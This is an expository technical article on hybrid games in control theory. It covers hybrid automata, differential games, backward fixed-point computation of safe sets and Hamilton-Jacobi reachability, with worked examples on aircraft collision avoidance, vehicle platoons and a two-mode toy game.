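# Hybrid games: adversarial games with continuous motion and discrete switching

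## What a hybrid game is

A hybrid game is a contest between opposing players over a system that changes both smoothly, according to differential equations, and abruptly, when the equations switch or the state jumps. The subject draws on game theory, control engineering and computer science, and most of its uses concern the worst case. Engineers designing a controller for an aircraft, a line of cars or a robot treat everything they do not control, from wind to nearby drivers, as an adversary, and ask whether the controller can still succeed against the worst that adversary could do. The adversary need not be hostile, or even a person. Engineers model wind as a player when they need a guarantee rather than good average performance.

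### Modes, flows and jumps

Two aircraft on converging courses show the ingredients. In a manoeuvre that Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, analyse, both aircraft fly straight until they come within a set distance of each other. Each then turns 90 degrees to its right, flies a half circle, and takes up its old heading again. The manoeuvre has three modes: cruise, avoid, and a second cruise. A mode is one of finitely many discrete conditions, each with its own equations of motion. Write (x, y) for the position of the second aircraft as seen from the first, ψ for the difference in heading, v₁ and v₂ for the speeds, and a prime for the rate of change over time. In the cruise modes

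x' = −v₁ + v₂ cos ψ,  y' = v₂ sin ψ,

and in the avoid mode, where both aircraft turn at one radian per unit of time,

x' = −v₁ + v₂ cos ψ + y,  y' = v₂ sin ψ − x.

A flow is motion under one mode's equations, and a jump is an instantaneous change of mode or state. Each jump has a guard, which must hold before the jump may happen, and a reset, which fixes the state just after it. Here the model lets the aircraft turn 90 degrees on the spot, so the reset rotates (x, y) by the same angle. A flow may continue only while a further condition, the invariant, holds, and the system must jump before the invariant fails. The avoid mode has a clock that starts at zero, and its invariant allows the clock to run only to π, the time a half circle takes.

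Ordinary autopilots have modes too. Tomlin and colleagues model an airliner with five modes. These differ in whether the autopilot is holding speed, flight path angle or altitude, and in whether the throttle has reached its limit and can no longer be used as a control.

The simplest hybrid system has a single mode. The example in the lecture notes *EE291E Hybrid Systems Lecture 1* is a bouncing ball, which falls under gravity g until its height is zero, when a reset changes its velocity from w to −cw, for some c between 0 and 1. A ball that leaves the ground at speed w stays up for 2w/g seconds, then for 2cw/g, then for 2c²w/g, and so on. If c is less than 1, these times add up to 2w/(g(1 − c)), so the ball bounces infinitely many times in a finite time, which is called Zeno behaviour. This idealisation is harmless for a ball, but in a game it can invalidate the result, because a controller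 could "stay safe" by jumping so often that time never reaches the dangerous moment. Tomlin and colleagues concede that their design algorithm cannot exclude this. As a practical remedy, they propose that the system spend some minimum time in each mode.

### The hybrid automaton

The usual formal model is the hybrid automaton, which one can draw as a graph. Each vertex is a mode, labelled with its differential equation and invariant, and each edge is a possible jump, labelled with its guard and reset. In *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (1996), the mode determines how the continuous state flows, and the continuous state forces a change of mode when it breaks an invariant.

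For a game, the model must also record who supplies which input. The automaton of Tomlin and colleagues is a collection H = (Q, X, Σ, V, Init, f, Inv, R), with these parts:

- Q is the finite set of modes and X = ℝⁿ the space of continuous states, so that a full state is a pair (q, x).
- Σ = Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ holds the discrete inputs, σ₁ for the controller and σ₂ for the adversary.
- V = U ∪ D holds the continuous inputs, u for the controller and d for the adversary.
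- Init is the set of starting states, and f gives the flow in each mode, x' = f(q, x, u, d).
- Inv lists the combinations of state and input under which the flow may continue.
- R, the reset relation, gives the states to which a jump may lead. It covers guards and resets together.

Between jumps, the mode and the discrete inputs stay constant while x follows f. Where Inv does not allow flow, R must allow at least one jump so that the system cannot get stuck. If R allows several, a cautious designer assumes the worst one will occur.

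In the aircraft manoeuvre, only the controller has a discrete input, the decision to begin the turn. In another model by Tomlin and colleagues, of automated highways, the adversary has discrete moves. Cars travel in platoons of up to twenty, one or two metres apart, with about fifty metres between platoons. The controller sets the acceleration of platoon A. The adversary sets the acceleration of platoon B, just ahead, and may also trigger a collision between neighbouring cars inside either platoon, which instantly changes a car's speed by up to about 3 metres per second. These collisions are acceptable in an emergency, but the controller must prevent A from running into B. The model combines four collision modes with nine modes that keep the speeds between zero and the limit, for thirty-six in total.

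A hybrid game must label each input with the player who controls it. Platzer's *Hybrid Systems & Games* illustrates this with a cart pushed by two parties, where x' = v, v' = a + d, and a and d can each be 1 or −1. A hybrid system model of the cart includes only the fact that a and d are chosen. Whether the cart can reach a given place depends on whether the two parties cooperate, which the model doesn't specify.

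### Playing in rounds

An automaton fixes what can happen, and a game needs rules for who moves when. Tomlin and colleagues state them in rounds. Each player controls some real-valued variables, and in every round each player picks one of two sorts of move:

- a discrete move, which updates some of the player's variables at once;
- a continuous move, which consists of a law for how the variables will evolve and an upper bound on how long the round may last.

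If any player picks a discrete move, the update happens and no time passes. If all pick continuous moves, the laws run simultaneously for the shortest of the chosen durations, and the next round begins. For example, if one player chooses ten seconds and the other chooses half a second, the laws run for half a second. In the automaton, u and d both affect the same state, so the players' variables are no longer separate, but the timing works the same way.

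That timing can decide the game by itself, as a toy example from Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, brings out. A runner needs e₁ seconds to reach a junction, e₂ more to reach either of two bridges, and e₃ to get from there to the goal, and she wins if she arrives in less than c seconds. Her opponent must block one of the bridges within b seconds of the start. If she commits to a bridge early, he blocks it. So she waits at the junction until the block has fallen, and she can force a win exactly when

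max(b, e₁) + e₂ + e₃ < c.

With e₁ = 2, e₂ = e₃ = 1 and c = 8, she wins if the opponent has five seconds to decide and loses if he has seven. Doing nothing is a move here, and Asarin, Maler and colleagues count it as one of the controller's options in *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*. Maler and colleagues identify the absence of turns as the new feature of real-time games, so the adversary may act while the controller is still waiting to act.

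Usage of the term varies. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) reserves "hybrid game" for games in which players choose only at discrete moments and the flow between those moments is deterministic, with only its duration left to choose. It uses "differential game" for a game with continuous inputs from both players and no mode switches, and "differential hybrid game" for a combination of the two. Tomlin and colleagues use "hybrid game" more broadly, for any game on a hybrid system in which opposing players control some of the continuous inputs, switches or durations, so the narrower kind is a special case.

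The study of continuous games is older than that of hybrid systems. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, when researchers there were asking how a missile should chase an aircraft, and he saw that they also had to ask how the aircraft should flee. In his report *Games of Pursuit* (1951), a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large car park, and a police car that cannot turn left chases a fugitive over a street grid in discrete steps. Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, recounts that the theory stayed in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published his book in 1965. Hybrid systems became a field some decades later. In *Anil Nerode on hybrid systems control*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), the logician Anil Nerode traces the field to a meeting around 1990 at which DARPA, the Pentagon's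 research agency, wanted software to help generals control battles in real time. Nerode chose the field's name for the workshops he then ran at Cornell. Alur's history slides record that hybrid automata featured at a workshop in Lyngby, Denmark, in October 1992, and the timed games of Maler and colleagues followed in 1995. *A Design Framework for Hierarchical, Hybrid Control* (Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry, 1997), written as part of a Californian transport programme, combined continuous games with hybrid systems by treating the design of a vehicle's controller as a game against whatever the surrounding vehicles might do.

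### The differential game inside a mode

Hold the mode fixed and what remains is a differential game of Isaacs's kind. The state obeys x' = f(x, u, d), and a payoff scores each play:

J = K(x(t₁)) + ∫ L(x, u, d) dt,

where the integral runs from the start to the final time t₁, L is a running cost and K a cost on the final state. The game is zero-sum: the controller picks u to make J small and the adversary picks d to make it large. (Safety games often reverse the signs, because J then measures distance from danger.)

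What each player may know is a delicate matter. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, assumes that both see the state exactly but usually not each other's input. The natural strategy would then be feedback, a rule u = φ(x). Many games, however, need feedback that changes abruptly from one state to the next, and with such a rule the differential equation may have no solution, or several. The standard way round this is the nonanticipative strategy, a rule φ that answers the opponent's whole input d(·) without using its future:

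if d₁(s) = d₂(s) for all s ≤ t, then φ(d₁)(s) = φ(d₂)(s) for all s ≤ t.

Now compare two versions of the game, one in which the controller has such a strategy and one in which the adversary has a strategy ψ of the same kind. If both give the same number, that number is the value of the game from the starting state x₀:

V(x₀) = inf_φ sup_d J(φ(d), d) = sup_ψ inf_u J(u, ψ(u)).

The value function assigns this number to every state. A saddle point is a pair of strategies (φ*, ψ*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

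J(φ*(d), d) ≤ V(x₀) ≤ J(u, ψ*(u)) for every u and d.

With φ* the controller never pays more than the value, and with ψ* the adversary never collects less.

The two versions can disagree, because a player who reacts to the opponent's present input has a small advantage at every instant. The Isaacs condition is the requirement that this advantage be worth nothing. Let p be a vector that stands for the slope of the value function, and let H = L + p·f. The condition is that, for every x and p,

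min_u max_d H(x, p, u, d) = max_d min_u H(x, p, u, d).

Isaacs' condition holds whenever the two inputs enter as separate terms, as in x' = u + d. Bernhard notes that pursuit-evasion games satisfy it because each side steers its own vehicle. It fails for x' = (u − d)² with both inputs in [−1, 1], if the controller wants x small. A controller who sees d can copy it and hold x still, but one who must choose first can do no better than u = 0, and x then grows at rate 1. Where the condition holds and the data are regular enough, the game has a value in nonanticipative strategies, and the competing definitions of value all give the same result. The value function then solves a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation.

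The Isaacs condition applies only to flows, so even when it holds in every mode, the outcome may depend on who commits first if both players can switch at the same instant. Tomlin and colleagues avoid the need for a saddle point by letting the adversary choose with knowledge of the controller's move. The result may be too pessimistic for the controller but never too optimistic.

### Who wins, what it is worth, what to build

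Isaacs distinguished games of kind, where the question is who wins, from games of degree, where the question is by how much. Solving a game of kind means finding the winning region, the set of starting states from which a player can reach its goal whatever the opponent does. For pursuit games, Bernhard cites theorems showing that, under the Isaacs condition, each starting state allows either the pursuer to force capture or the evader to force escape. Solving a game of degree means finding the value function. Lygeros and colleagues turn a game of degree into a game of kind by setting a threshold for acceptable cost. The controller wins if it can keep the cost acceptable against every allowed disturbance.

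An engineer's third question is which controller to build, and answering the other two does not always settle it. A nonanticipative strategy may use the adversary's entire past input, which a real controller can seldom measure. Optimal feedback typically depends on the slope of the value function, and Bernhard points out that a numerical method can approximate the values well and still get the slopes wrong. Safety is easier, because any control that keeps the state inside the winning region is enough. Tomlin and colleagues therefore compute a set of permitted inputs at each state. The controller can use any available input u when the state is well inside the region, but its choice is restricted at the boundary.

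### A two-mode example

In a small example of a hybrid game, a point moves on a line by x' = u + d, and the controller loses as soon as x ≤ 0. There are two modes, and a clock z measures the time since the game last entered mode B.

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's input u | between −1 and 1 | between −3 and 3 |
| Adversary's input d | between −2 and 2 | between −2 and 2 |
| Who can end the mode | the controller, at any time | the adversary, once z ≥ T |
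| Effect of the jump | x becomes x − 1, z restarts at 0 | x stays as it is |

The adversary can push harder than the controller in mode A, but the controller can push harder in mode B. Switching to B reduces the distance x by 1, so the controller loses immediately if it switches when x is 1 or less. Once in B, the controller can stay there for at least T seconds. After that, the adversary may force a return to A at any time, and the controller may switch back to B by giving up another unit of distance.

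This game avoids some of the usual complications. Only one player can jump in each mode, so no tie-break is necessary. The Isaacs condition holds in both modes because the inputs enter as a sum. If T is greater than zero, every trip through B lasts at least T seconds, which excludes Zeno behaviour. The three questions still apply. The first is who wins, meaning from which starting points the controller can keep x above 0 forever. The second is what the game is worth, which could be the smallest distance from 0 that the controller has to accept during play. The third is how to build the controller, which means choosing u in each mode and deciding when the benefit of jumping to B outweighs the drawback, which depends on T.

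## Finding the safe states by working backward

Suppose play in the two-mode example starts in mode A at x = 0.5. Although x is still above 0, the controller has already lost, because the adversary can make x fall by at least 1 per second and jumping to mode B would reduce x by 1. To find the winning region, a designer has to discard all such states.

In a safety game, the designer specifies a set F of safe states, and the controller wins if the state never leaves F. Tomlin and colleagues solve safety games by working backward from failure. They start with F, remove the states from which the adversary can force an exit, then remove those from which it can force the game into a removed state, and repeat until there are no more states to remove.

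The method depends on F having a single largest controlled invariant subset, written W*, which is the controller's winning region. A set is controlled invariant if the controller, starting inside it, can stay inside whatever the adversary does. Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (2008), in *Hybrid Systems*, show that the union of two such sets is also controlled invariant, because the controller can follow one set's rule wherever that set applies and the other set's rule elsewhere. This is why W* exists. They also show that in a safety game, if some controller can keep the state in F, then so can one that looks only at the current state.

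### Ten states and no flow

Without flows, the method is easy to carry out by hand. Tomlin and colleagues trace the finite version to a problem that Alonzo Church posed in 1962 while studying digital circuits. Lygeros and colleagues work through an example with ten states, where states 9 and 10 are unsafe. At each step the controller and the adversary both pick 1 or 2, and the two picks determine the next state.

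Only states 4, 5 and 8 have transitions that leave the safe set in one step. In state 4 the controller can stay safe by picking 1. In states 5 and 8 neither pick keeps the play safe, so the first pass removes both. The second pass removes state 4, because the adversary can now pick 1 and push the play out of the reduced set whatever the controller does. It also removes state 6, because the adversary has a winning reply to each of the controller's picks. States 1, 2, 3 and 7 remain, and a third pass removes nothing. The controller must pick 2 in states 1 and 3 and pick 1 in state 7, and in state 2 it may pick either.

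Once a pass removes a state, later passes never add it back. Lygeros and colleagues point out that without this rule, state 10 would count as safe after one pass, because the play can move from there back into F. Each pass either removes a state or ends the procedure, so the procedure always reaches an answer when the system is finite.

### Three operators

In a hybrid game, the adversary can drive the state out of a set K by a jump or a flow. The controller can respond by steering or by jumping to safety first. Tomlin and colleagues use one operator for each part of this contest. Kᶜ denotes the set of states outside K.

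- Pre1(K) contains the states in K from which the controller can force a jump that stays in K. The controller needs an input (σ₁, u) such that, for every adversary input (σ₂, d), the flow cannot continue and every possible jump lands in K.
- Pre2(Kᶜ) contains Kᶜ itself, together with the states in K from which the adversary may force a jump out of K. For every (σ₁, u) there must be some (σ₂, d) that allows a jump into Kᶜ.
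- Reach(G, E) contains the states from which, for every controller input u(·), the adversary has an input d(·) that makes the flow arrive in G without touching E on the way.

The definitions deliberately favour the adversary. The controller can rely on a jump only if it can force the jump and every possible result is good. The adversary needs only a possible jump with at least one bad result. It also chooses second, as before.

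Reach describes a race within a single mode to either G, the bad set, or E, the states from which the controller can escape by jumping. Tomlin and colleagues compute Reach by solving linked Hamilton-Jacobi equations, one for the growth of each set.

The iteration starts from W₀ = F, and each pass removes the states from which the adversary wins the race:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ \ Reach(Pre2(Wᵢᶜ), Pre1(Wᵢ)).

It stops when Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ. This final set is called a fixed point, because applying the operation again leaves it unchanged.

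Lygeros and colleagues prove that if the iteration stops, the fixed point is W*. The adversary cannot win the race from a state that survived, so the controller either stays in the set by steering or reaches a point where it can force a jump to another surviving state, from which the same argument applies. From a state that some pass removed, the adversary can force the play, in finite time and with at most one jump, either out of F or into a state that an earlier pass removed. Only finitely many passes came earlier, so the play must eventually leave F.

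The argument for surviving states counts jumps rather than elapsed time, so Zeno behaviour can make it fail. Suppose the controller can jump freely between two copies of mode A. Since x falls whenever time passes, the controller should lose from every state. But it can force a safe jump from every safe state, so Pre1(F) = F, the first pass removes nothing, and the iteration returns all of F as the winning region. Tomlin and colleagues got the same kind of false answer for their autopilot, which could avoid leaving its speed and climb limits by switching modes infinitely often in zero time. They prevented this by requiring a minimum stay in each mode.

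### The two-mode example when T is at least 1

In the example, F is the set of states with x above 0 in either mode. The false fixed point cannot arise because T is above zero. Let c be the number of seconds left before the adversary may end mode B, so c = T − z until the clock reaches T, and c = 0 afterwards.

**Pass 1.** The controller can force a safe jump from A when x is above 1, because the jump subtracts 1. The adversary's jump from B to A doesn't change x, so it cannot cause an immediate loss. In A, the adversary sets d = −2, which makes x fall by at least 1 per second. If x starts at 1 or less, it reaches 0 before the controller can jump safely, so this pass removes those states from A. It removes nothing in B, where the controller can set u = 3 and make x rise by at least 1 per second.

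**Pass 2.** Returning to A with x ≤ 1 now counts as a loss. With c seconds left, the controller can guarantee raising x by c, but no more than that if d = −2. So a state in B survives only if x + c > 1.

**Pass 3.** Immediately after a jump from A, c equals T. A jump from position x leads to x − 1, so it is safe only if x − 1 + T > 1, or x > 2 − T. When T is at least 1, every x above 1 already satisfies this, so the pass removes nothing and the iteration stops.

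The winning region is therefore x > 1 in mode A, and both x > 0 and x + c > 1 in mode B. With T = 1, for example, the controller can jump from x = 1.1 to 0.1, climb back to 1.1 in the one second it is guaranteed, and repeat this forever.

### Forbidding only the moves that lose

The least restrictive controller forbids only the moves that could take the state out of W*. In the construction of Tomlin and colleagues, it rules out any jump that might land outside W*. On the boundary of W*, it also rules out any steering input that would let the adversary push the state out, unless the controller jumps back into W* at that moment.

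In mode B of the example, the control needed depends on which part of the boundary the state is near. While c is above 1, the controller only has to keep x from reaching 0, and u = 2 is enough to hold x level against the adversary. Where x + c is close to 1 and the clock is still running, x has to rise as fast as c falls, which requires u = 3. After the clock has run out, x must stay above 1, and u = 2 is enough again.

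Lygeros and colleagues give two reasons for wanting such a permissive rule. First, a controller can meet a safety requirement and still be useless, for example by blocking all movement, and a designer with many permitted moves is more likely to find a sensible controller. Second, designers usually have other aims, ranked by priority. In the automated highway model, Tomlin and colleagues suggest choosing among the safe accelerations for comfort or fuel economy.

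Permitted moves can also depend on one another. Lygeros and colleagues analyse a steam boiler in which two pumps must keep the water above a minimum level, while the adversary changes the rate at which water leaves as steam. The pumps take time to start. At high water levels both may be off, and at the lowest safe level both must be on. In some states in between, either pump may be off only if the other is on, so a separate rule for each pump can't describe the permitted moves.

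Lygeros and colleagues prove that the least restrictive controller is unique for finite systems and for purely continuous ones, but they only conjecture that it exists and is unique for safety problems in general. A rule based only on the current state can let the controller wait too long. In mode A of the example, waiting is safe at every x above 1, but a controller that always waits will lose, because at x = 1 it is too late to jump. Tomlin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring F to include its boundary. If x = 0 counted as safe, the controller could wait until x was exactly 1 and then jump. In the game as stated, the designer has to add a margin, for instance by jumping at x = 1.1.

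Outside W*, the least restrictive controller allows every move, since none guarantees safety. Lygeros and colleagues remark that the controller "might as well give up", which is reasonable only if the adversary will do its worst. Wind is rarely the worst possible disturbance, so an engineer would still want a rule for choosing the best available move.

### When T is below 1

If T is less than 1, the first two passes go as before, but the third does not end the iteration. Each trip through B uses 1 unit of distance and guarantees a gain of only T, so the controller returns to A with 1 − T less than it had. Raising the threshold for leaving B safely raises the threshold in A on the next pass, which raises the threshold in B on the pass after that, and so on. For T = 0.6, the thresholds are as follows.

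| After pass | In A, x must exceed | On entering B, x must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The threshold in A rises without bound, from 1 to 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and so on, increasing by 1 − T for each round trip. It eventually passes every starting point, so none is safe. A start at x = 10 in A stays in the set for 46 passes and is removed on the 47th. But some states remain after any finite number of passes, so no two successive sets are equal and the iteration never ends.

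The adversary wins by setting d = −2 throughout and ending mode B as soon as the clock allows. The controller can still delay the loss. From x = 10, it survives for 10 seconds if it stays in A and for 14.6 seconds if it jumps at every opportunity. Since both plays end in a loss, the least restrictive controller permits both.

### Why the procedure may never finish

Tomlin and colleagues call the procedure semi-decidable when a computer can evaluate the three operators. Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli explain in *Revisiting Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that this means the procedure may not terminate, but its answer is correct whenever it does. In the example with T = 0.6, it can fail to terminate because the adversary may need more and more jumps to win as the starting point moves further away, and each pass accounts for only one more jump. This happens even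 though every set has straight edges, each pass takes a few lines of arithmetic, and there is no Zeno behaviour.

A person can see the pattern in the table and conclude that no start is safe, but the procedure cannot, because it only compares each set with the one before it. Stopping it when the changes become small can give a wrong answer. With T = 0.999, the threshold in A rises by 0.001 per round trip and is only about 1.5 after a thousand passes. A program that stopped when no threshold moved by more than 0.01 would finish on the third pass and report that every start above 1 in A is safe, although none is.

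Margellos and Lygeros (2013), in *Viable set computation for hybrid systems*, confirm that the 2000 procedure is not guaranteed to reach a fixed point. They also prove that, if the number of jumps and the time are capped, their version of the iteration computes exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe within those caps. Stopping early therefore gives a valid guarantee for a limited horizon. This is enough for many purposes, and Tomlin and colleagues note that people usually want finite-time computations in practice.

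Gao, Lygeros and Quincampoix (2007), in *On the Reachability Problem for Uncertain Hybrid Systems*, show that under certain assumptions the iteration converges to the largest safe set. It can converge without terminating. With T = 0.6, the sets converge to the empty set, but no pass reaches it. Margellos and Lygeros find that even infinitely many passes may not be enough, because the set they converge to may itself contain losing states, and the iteration then has to start again from that set. Their proof assumes that neither player can decide when a jump happens, which excludes the two-mode example. They say they could relax this assumption when the states where the controller can force jumps do not overlap with those where the adversary can, which is the case in the example.

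*Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation* (2013) uses templates to avoid iteration, which may not terminate even where each backward step is easy. The designer guesses the form of a controlled invariant set, leaves its dimensions as unknowns, and solves for them. In the two-mode example one might guess that A is safe for x > a, and that B is safe for x > b together with x + c > e. A return from B to A is safe if e is at least a. A jump from A to B is safe if a − 1 is at least b and a − 1 + T is at least e. Together these require a − 1 + T to be at least a, so T must be at least 1. For such T, the smallest solution is a = 1, b = 0, e = 1, which is the region that the iteration found. For smaller T the algebra shows that there is no solution, a case the iteration could never settle. However, a template may have no solution only because the safe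 set has another shape.

### From definitions to working computations

Lygeros and colleagues call the procedure a "pseudo-algorithm" because it defines what its operators must contain but not how to compute them. A program also needs a way to store arbitrary sets of states. Reach is the hardest operator to compute, and mistakes are easy to make even for linear hybrid automata, where the sets are polyhedra and the velocity in each mode can take any value in a fixed polyhedron. Benerecetti and colleagues study a version in which the adversary chooses the whole flow and the controller can only jump.

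They found errors in two earlier computations. Howard Wong-Toi's 1997 method split the controller's escape set into convex pieces, found the states from which the adversary could avoid each piece, and kept the states common to all the results. But an adversary that can avoid either of two pieces may be unable to avoid both on the same path. A formula published for a later tool, HoneyTech, avoided this error but mishandled whether sets include their boundaries. Both errors count some states as wins for the adversary when they are not. A controller built on such a result should still be safe, but the designer may conclude that no controller exists when one does.

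The corrected method always completes its Reach computation, though the outer iteration may still run forever. Benerecetti and colleagues tested it on a toy truck that must avoid rectangular pits. The truck travels in one of four diagonal directions and can turn left or right by 90 degrees, but must wait one time unit between turns. With two pits, the first pass removes the positions from which the truck drives into a pit before it may turn. The second removes a region from which the truck can turn in time, but only into a state the first pass removed. The third pass finds nothing more to remove. Running time grew roughly linearly with the number of pits, up to nine, whereas HoneyTech's had grown exponentially up to six. Benerecetti and colleagues compare only the trends because the hardware differed.

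Balluchi, Benvenuti and colleagues (2003) tested the procedure on a heating system in which both the controller and the adversary had discrete and continuous moves. Their paper, *Controller synthesis for hybrid systems with a lower bound on event separation*, says the main difficulty is the race that Reach describes, where the adversary has to reach its own target while avoiding the controller's. The heating system has minimum delays between successive jumps, like the T seconds in mode B. Modelling such delays normally requires clocks, and each clock adds a dimension to the differential game. The paper instead reduces the timing information to discrete facts about whether a jump is currently possible, then solves the games in a smaller state space. This gave the maximal set of safe controllers for the heating system. The reduction relies on the delays, so it doesn't work for a system in which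 a player may jump again at any moment.

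## Value functions and numerical reachability with switches

A program usually uses a function l(x) to represent each set that the fixed-point iteration produces. The function is zero or negative on the set and positive elsewhere, so the set is the zero sublevel set of l. For example, l(x, y) = x² + y² − 25 represents a disc of radius 5 centered at the origin. A value function can represent the adversary's winning region in the same way, if it is zero or negative exactly where the adversary wins. Finding that region then amounts to solving a partial differential equation.

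### The equation for a single mode

Let l ≤ 0 mark the unsafe states, and let play run from time t to a fixed end T. The score of a play is the lowest value that l takes along the way, so a play that touches the unsafe set even once scores zero or less. The controller wants a high score and the adversary a low one. If the adversary answers with a nonanticipative strategy ψ, the value function is

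V(x, t) = inf_ψ sup_u min { l(x(s)) : t ≤ s ≤ T }.

The states with V(x, t) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the adversary can force the play into the unsafe set by time T. All other states are in the controller's winning region for that horizon.

To get an equation for V, split the play into a first short interval δ and the rest. The score is the lower of l now and the score the players can still bring about from the next state:

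V(x, t) ≈ min { l(x), max_u min_d V(x + δ f(x, u, d), t + δ) }.

For small δ, the value at the next state is about V + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f), where ∇V is the slope of V. Substitute this, subtract V from both sides and let δ shrink. Only the sign of the second term matters, so δ drops out and leaves the HJI equation for reachable sets:

min { l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

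Neither expression may be negative, and at every state at least one is zero. The two-mode example, without its jumps and with l = x, shows both cases. In mode A the adversary makes x fall by 1 per second, so V = x − (T − t). Here ∂V/∂t = 1 and the largest ∇V·f the controller can guarantee is −1, so the second expression is zero. In mode B the controller can make x rise, so x is lowest at the start of play. Therefore V = x, and the first expression is zero.

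Tomlin and colleagues used an older form that scores only the final state. They had to stop V from rising again once it reached zero, because a play that crossed the unsafe set and came out the other side would otherwise have counted as safe. The derivation also assumes that V is smooth, but V often has kinks where the best input changes abruptly. The accepted remedy is the viscosity solution, which is found by adding a small smoothing term to the equation, solving it, and taking the limit as the term goes to zero.

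### Two aircraft and a protected zone

In the aircraft example, each aircraft has a protected zone, a cylinder 2.5 nautical miles in radius and 1,000 feet high, and a conflict occurs when two zones overlap. At a fixed altitude, the second aircraft as seen from the first must therefore stay outside a disc of radius 5 nautical miles, and l is the function given above. Tomlin and colleagues fix both speeds at the same value and set the headings 120 degrees apart. The design problem is to choose when to start the turn and how wide to make it.

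The iteration reaches its fixed point after three passes. In the first cruise mode, it yields two lines in the plane of relative positions. The aircraft must not turn before they reach the first line, may turn between the two, and must turn at the second. From some positions the manoeuvre cannot prevent a conflict, and wider turns leave fewer of these positions.

The two lines follow from simple geometry. Let w be the velocity of the second aircraft relative to the first while both cruise. Both aircraft fly half circles of the same size, so their relative position, measured in fixed compass directions, also follows a half circle. This half circle has radius |w|, because the aircraft turn at one radian per unit of time, and it rejoins the original line of approach 2|w| further on. The manoeuvre works if the half circle goes around the protected disc. On a relative course aimed at the centre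 of the disc, the turn must start at a distance between 5 and 2|w| − 5 from the centre. If the turn starts earlier, the second aircraft rejoins the line before it has passed the disc.

With headings 120 degrees apart, |w| is about 1.73 times the aircraft's turning radius. If that radius is 5 nautical miles, the turn can safely start at any distance between 5 and 12.3 miles. If it is below 2.9 miles, there is no safe time to start the turn. A course that would only clip the disc on the side of the turn needs a wider arc, with |w| up to 10. A turning radius of about 5.8 miles therefore resolves every conflict that the aircraft detect early enough.

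The other two examples of Tomlin and colleagues also have continuous inputs. For the airliner, the tube removes two corners of the permitted range of speed and flight path angle: slow steep climbs, where even full thrust cannot hold the speed, and fast steep descents. For the platoons, the score is the smallest gap ever reached between A and B. In the worst case, both collisions happen at once, at the highest permitted relative speed, and B then brakes as hard as it can. A's best reply is also to brake as hard as it can, and the two strategies form a saddle point. Tomlin and colleagues warn against trusting intuition here, because hard braking may not be optimal if the specification tolerates gentle collisions between platoons.

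### One inequality for all the modes

The iteration alternates between the flows within modes and the jumps between them. In 2000, one pass on the aircraft example took about 75 minutes on a grid of some 90,000 points. Users often had to code the jump sets by hand. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (Borquez, Peng and colleagues, 2023) replaces the alternation with a single equation that covers all modes and is solved once.

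Their model has two kinds of jump. A controlled switch is available to the controller at any time while the state is in Sᵢ, the region where mode qᵢ may flow. A forced switch must happen when the state leaves Sᵢ, and if there are several, the controller picks one. Either kind may reset the state from x to Rᵢⱼ(x). They state the result for a controller that wants to reach a goal, where a function g is zero or less, so the controller now makes V small and the adversary makes it large. Inside Sᵢ,

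min { g(x) − V(x, qᵢ, t), ∂V/∂t + max_d min_u ∇V·fᵢ(x, u, d), minⱼ V(Rᵢⱼ(x), qⱼ, t) − V(x, qᵢ, t) } = 0,

where j runs over the modes that the controller can switch to. Outside Sᵢ,

V(x, qᵢ, t) = minₖ V(Rᵢₖ(x), qₖ, t),

where k runs over the forced switches. At the end, V(x, qᵢ, T) = g(x).

The first two terms are the single-mode equation with the players' aims exchanged. The third requires that V never exceed the value on the far side of an available jump, and it is zero where jumping is optimal. (As printed, max_d min_u gives the controller the last word, although the definition of the game gives it to the adversary. The two orders agree under the Isaacs condition.)

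The equation applies, for example, to a robot dog that walks along a corridor at 3 metres per second and crawls at 1. A table one metre wide stands between the dog and its goal, and walking into the table freezes the dog permanently. With three seconds left, the computed tube extends 7 metres back from the goal, because the dog can walk for one second, crawl under the table for one second, and walk for another.

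The algorithm follows the equation closely:

1. Lay a grid over the continuous states and set V = g at every grid point in every mode.
2. Step back in time by δ. In each mode, add δ · max_d min_u ∇V·fᵢ to V.
3. At each grid point inside Sᵢ, replace V by the smallest of g, V and the values that the controlled switches lead to. Outside Sᵢ, replace V by the best value that a forced switch leads to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the horizon is used up.

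Borquez and colleagues recomputed the aircraft example on a grid of 301 × 301 × 11 points, with the timer as the last dimension. Their method took 3.9 minutes, compared with 16 for an iterative program from 2000, and the two answers differed at 0.043 per cent of the points. On a one-legged jumping robot, it took 7.5 minutes, compared with 15.6.

This formulation restricts the adversary to the continuous disturbance d and gives every discrete choice to the controller, whereas the automaton of Tomlin and colleagues gives the adversary discrete inputs too. Borquez and colleagues note that replacing min over k with max makes a forced switch adversarial. That change covers an adversary who chooses where a forced jump leads, but not one who chooses when to jump, as in mode B of the two-mode example. In that example, one can make the return to A automatic at z = T because the adversary gains nothing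 by waiting. A game where waiting sometimes helps the adversary would need another term in the equation.

For safety, they say in words that the failure set replaces the goal, the players swap roles and the controller's choice of switch becomes a maximisation. Written out, with l ≤ 0 on the failure set, this gives

min { l(x) − V, max [ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·fᵢ, maxⱼ V(Rᵢⱼ(x), qⱼ, t) − V ] } = 0.

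The l term stays outside the inner maximum because a jump cannot undo a failure that has already happened.

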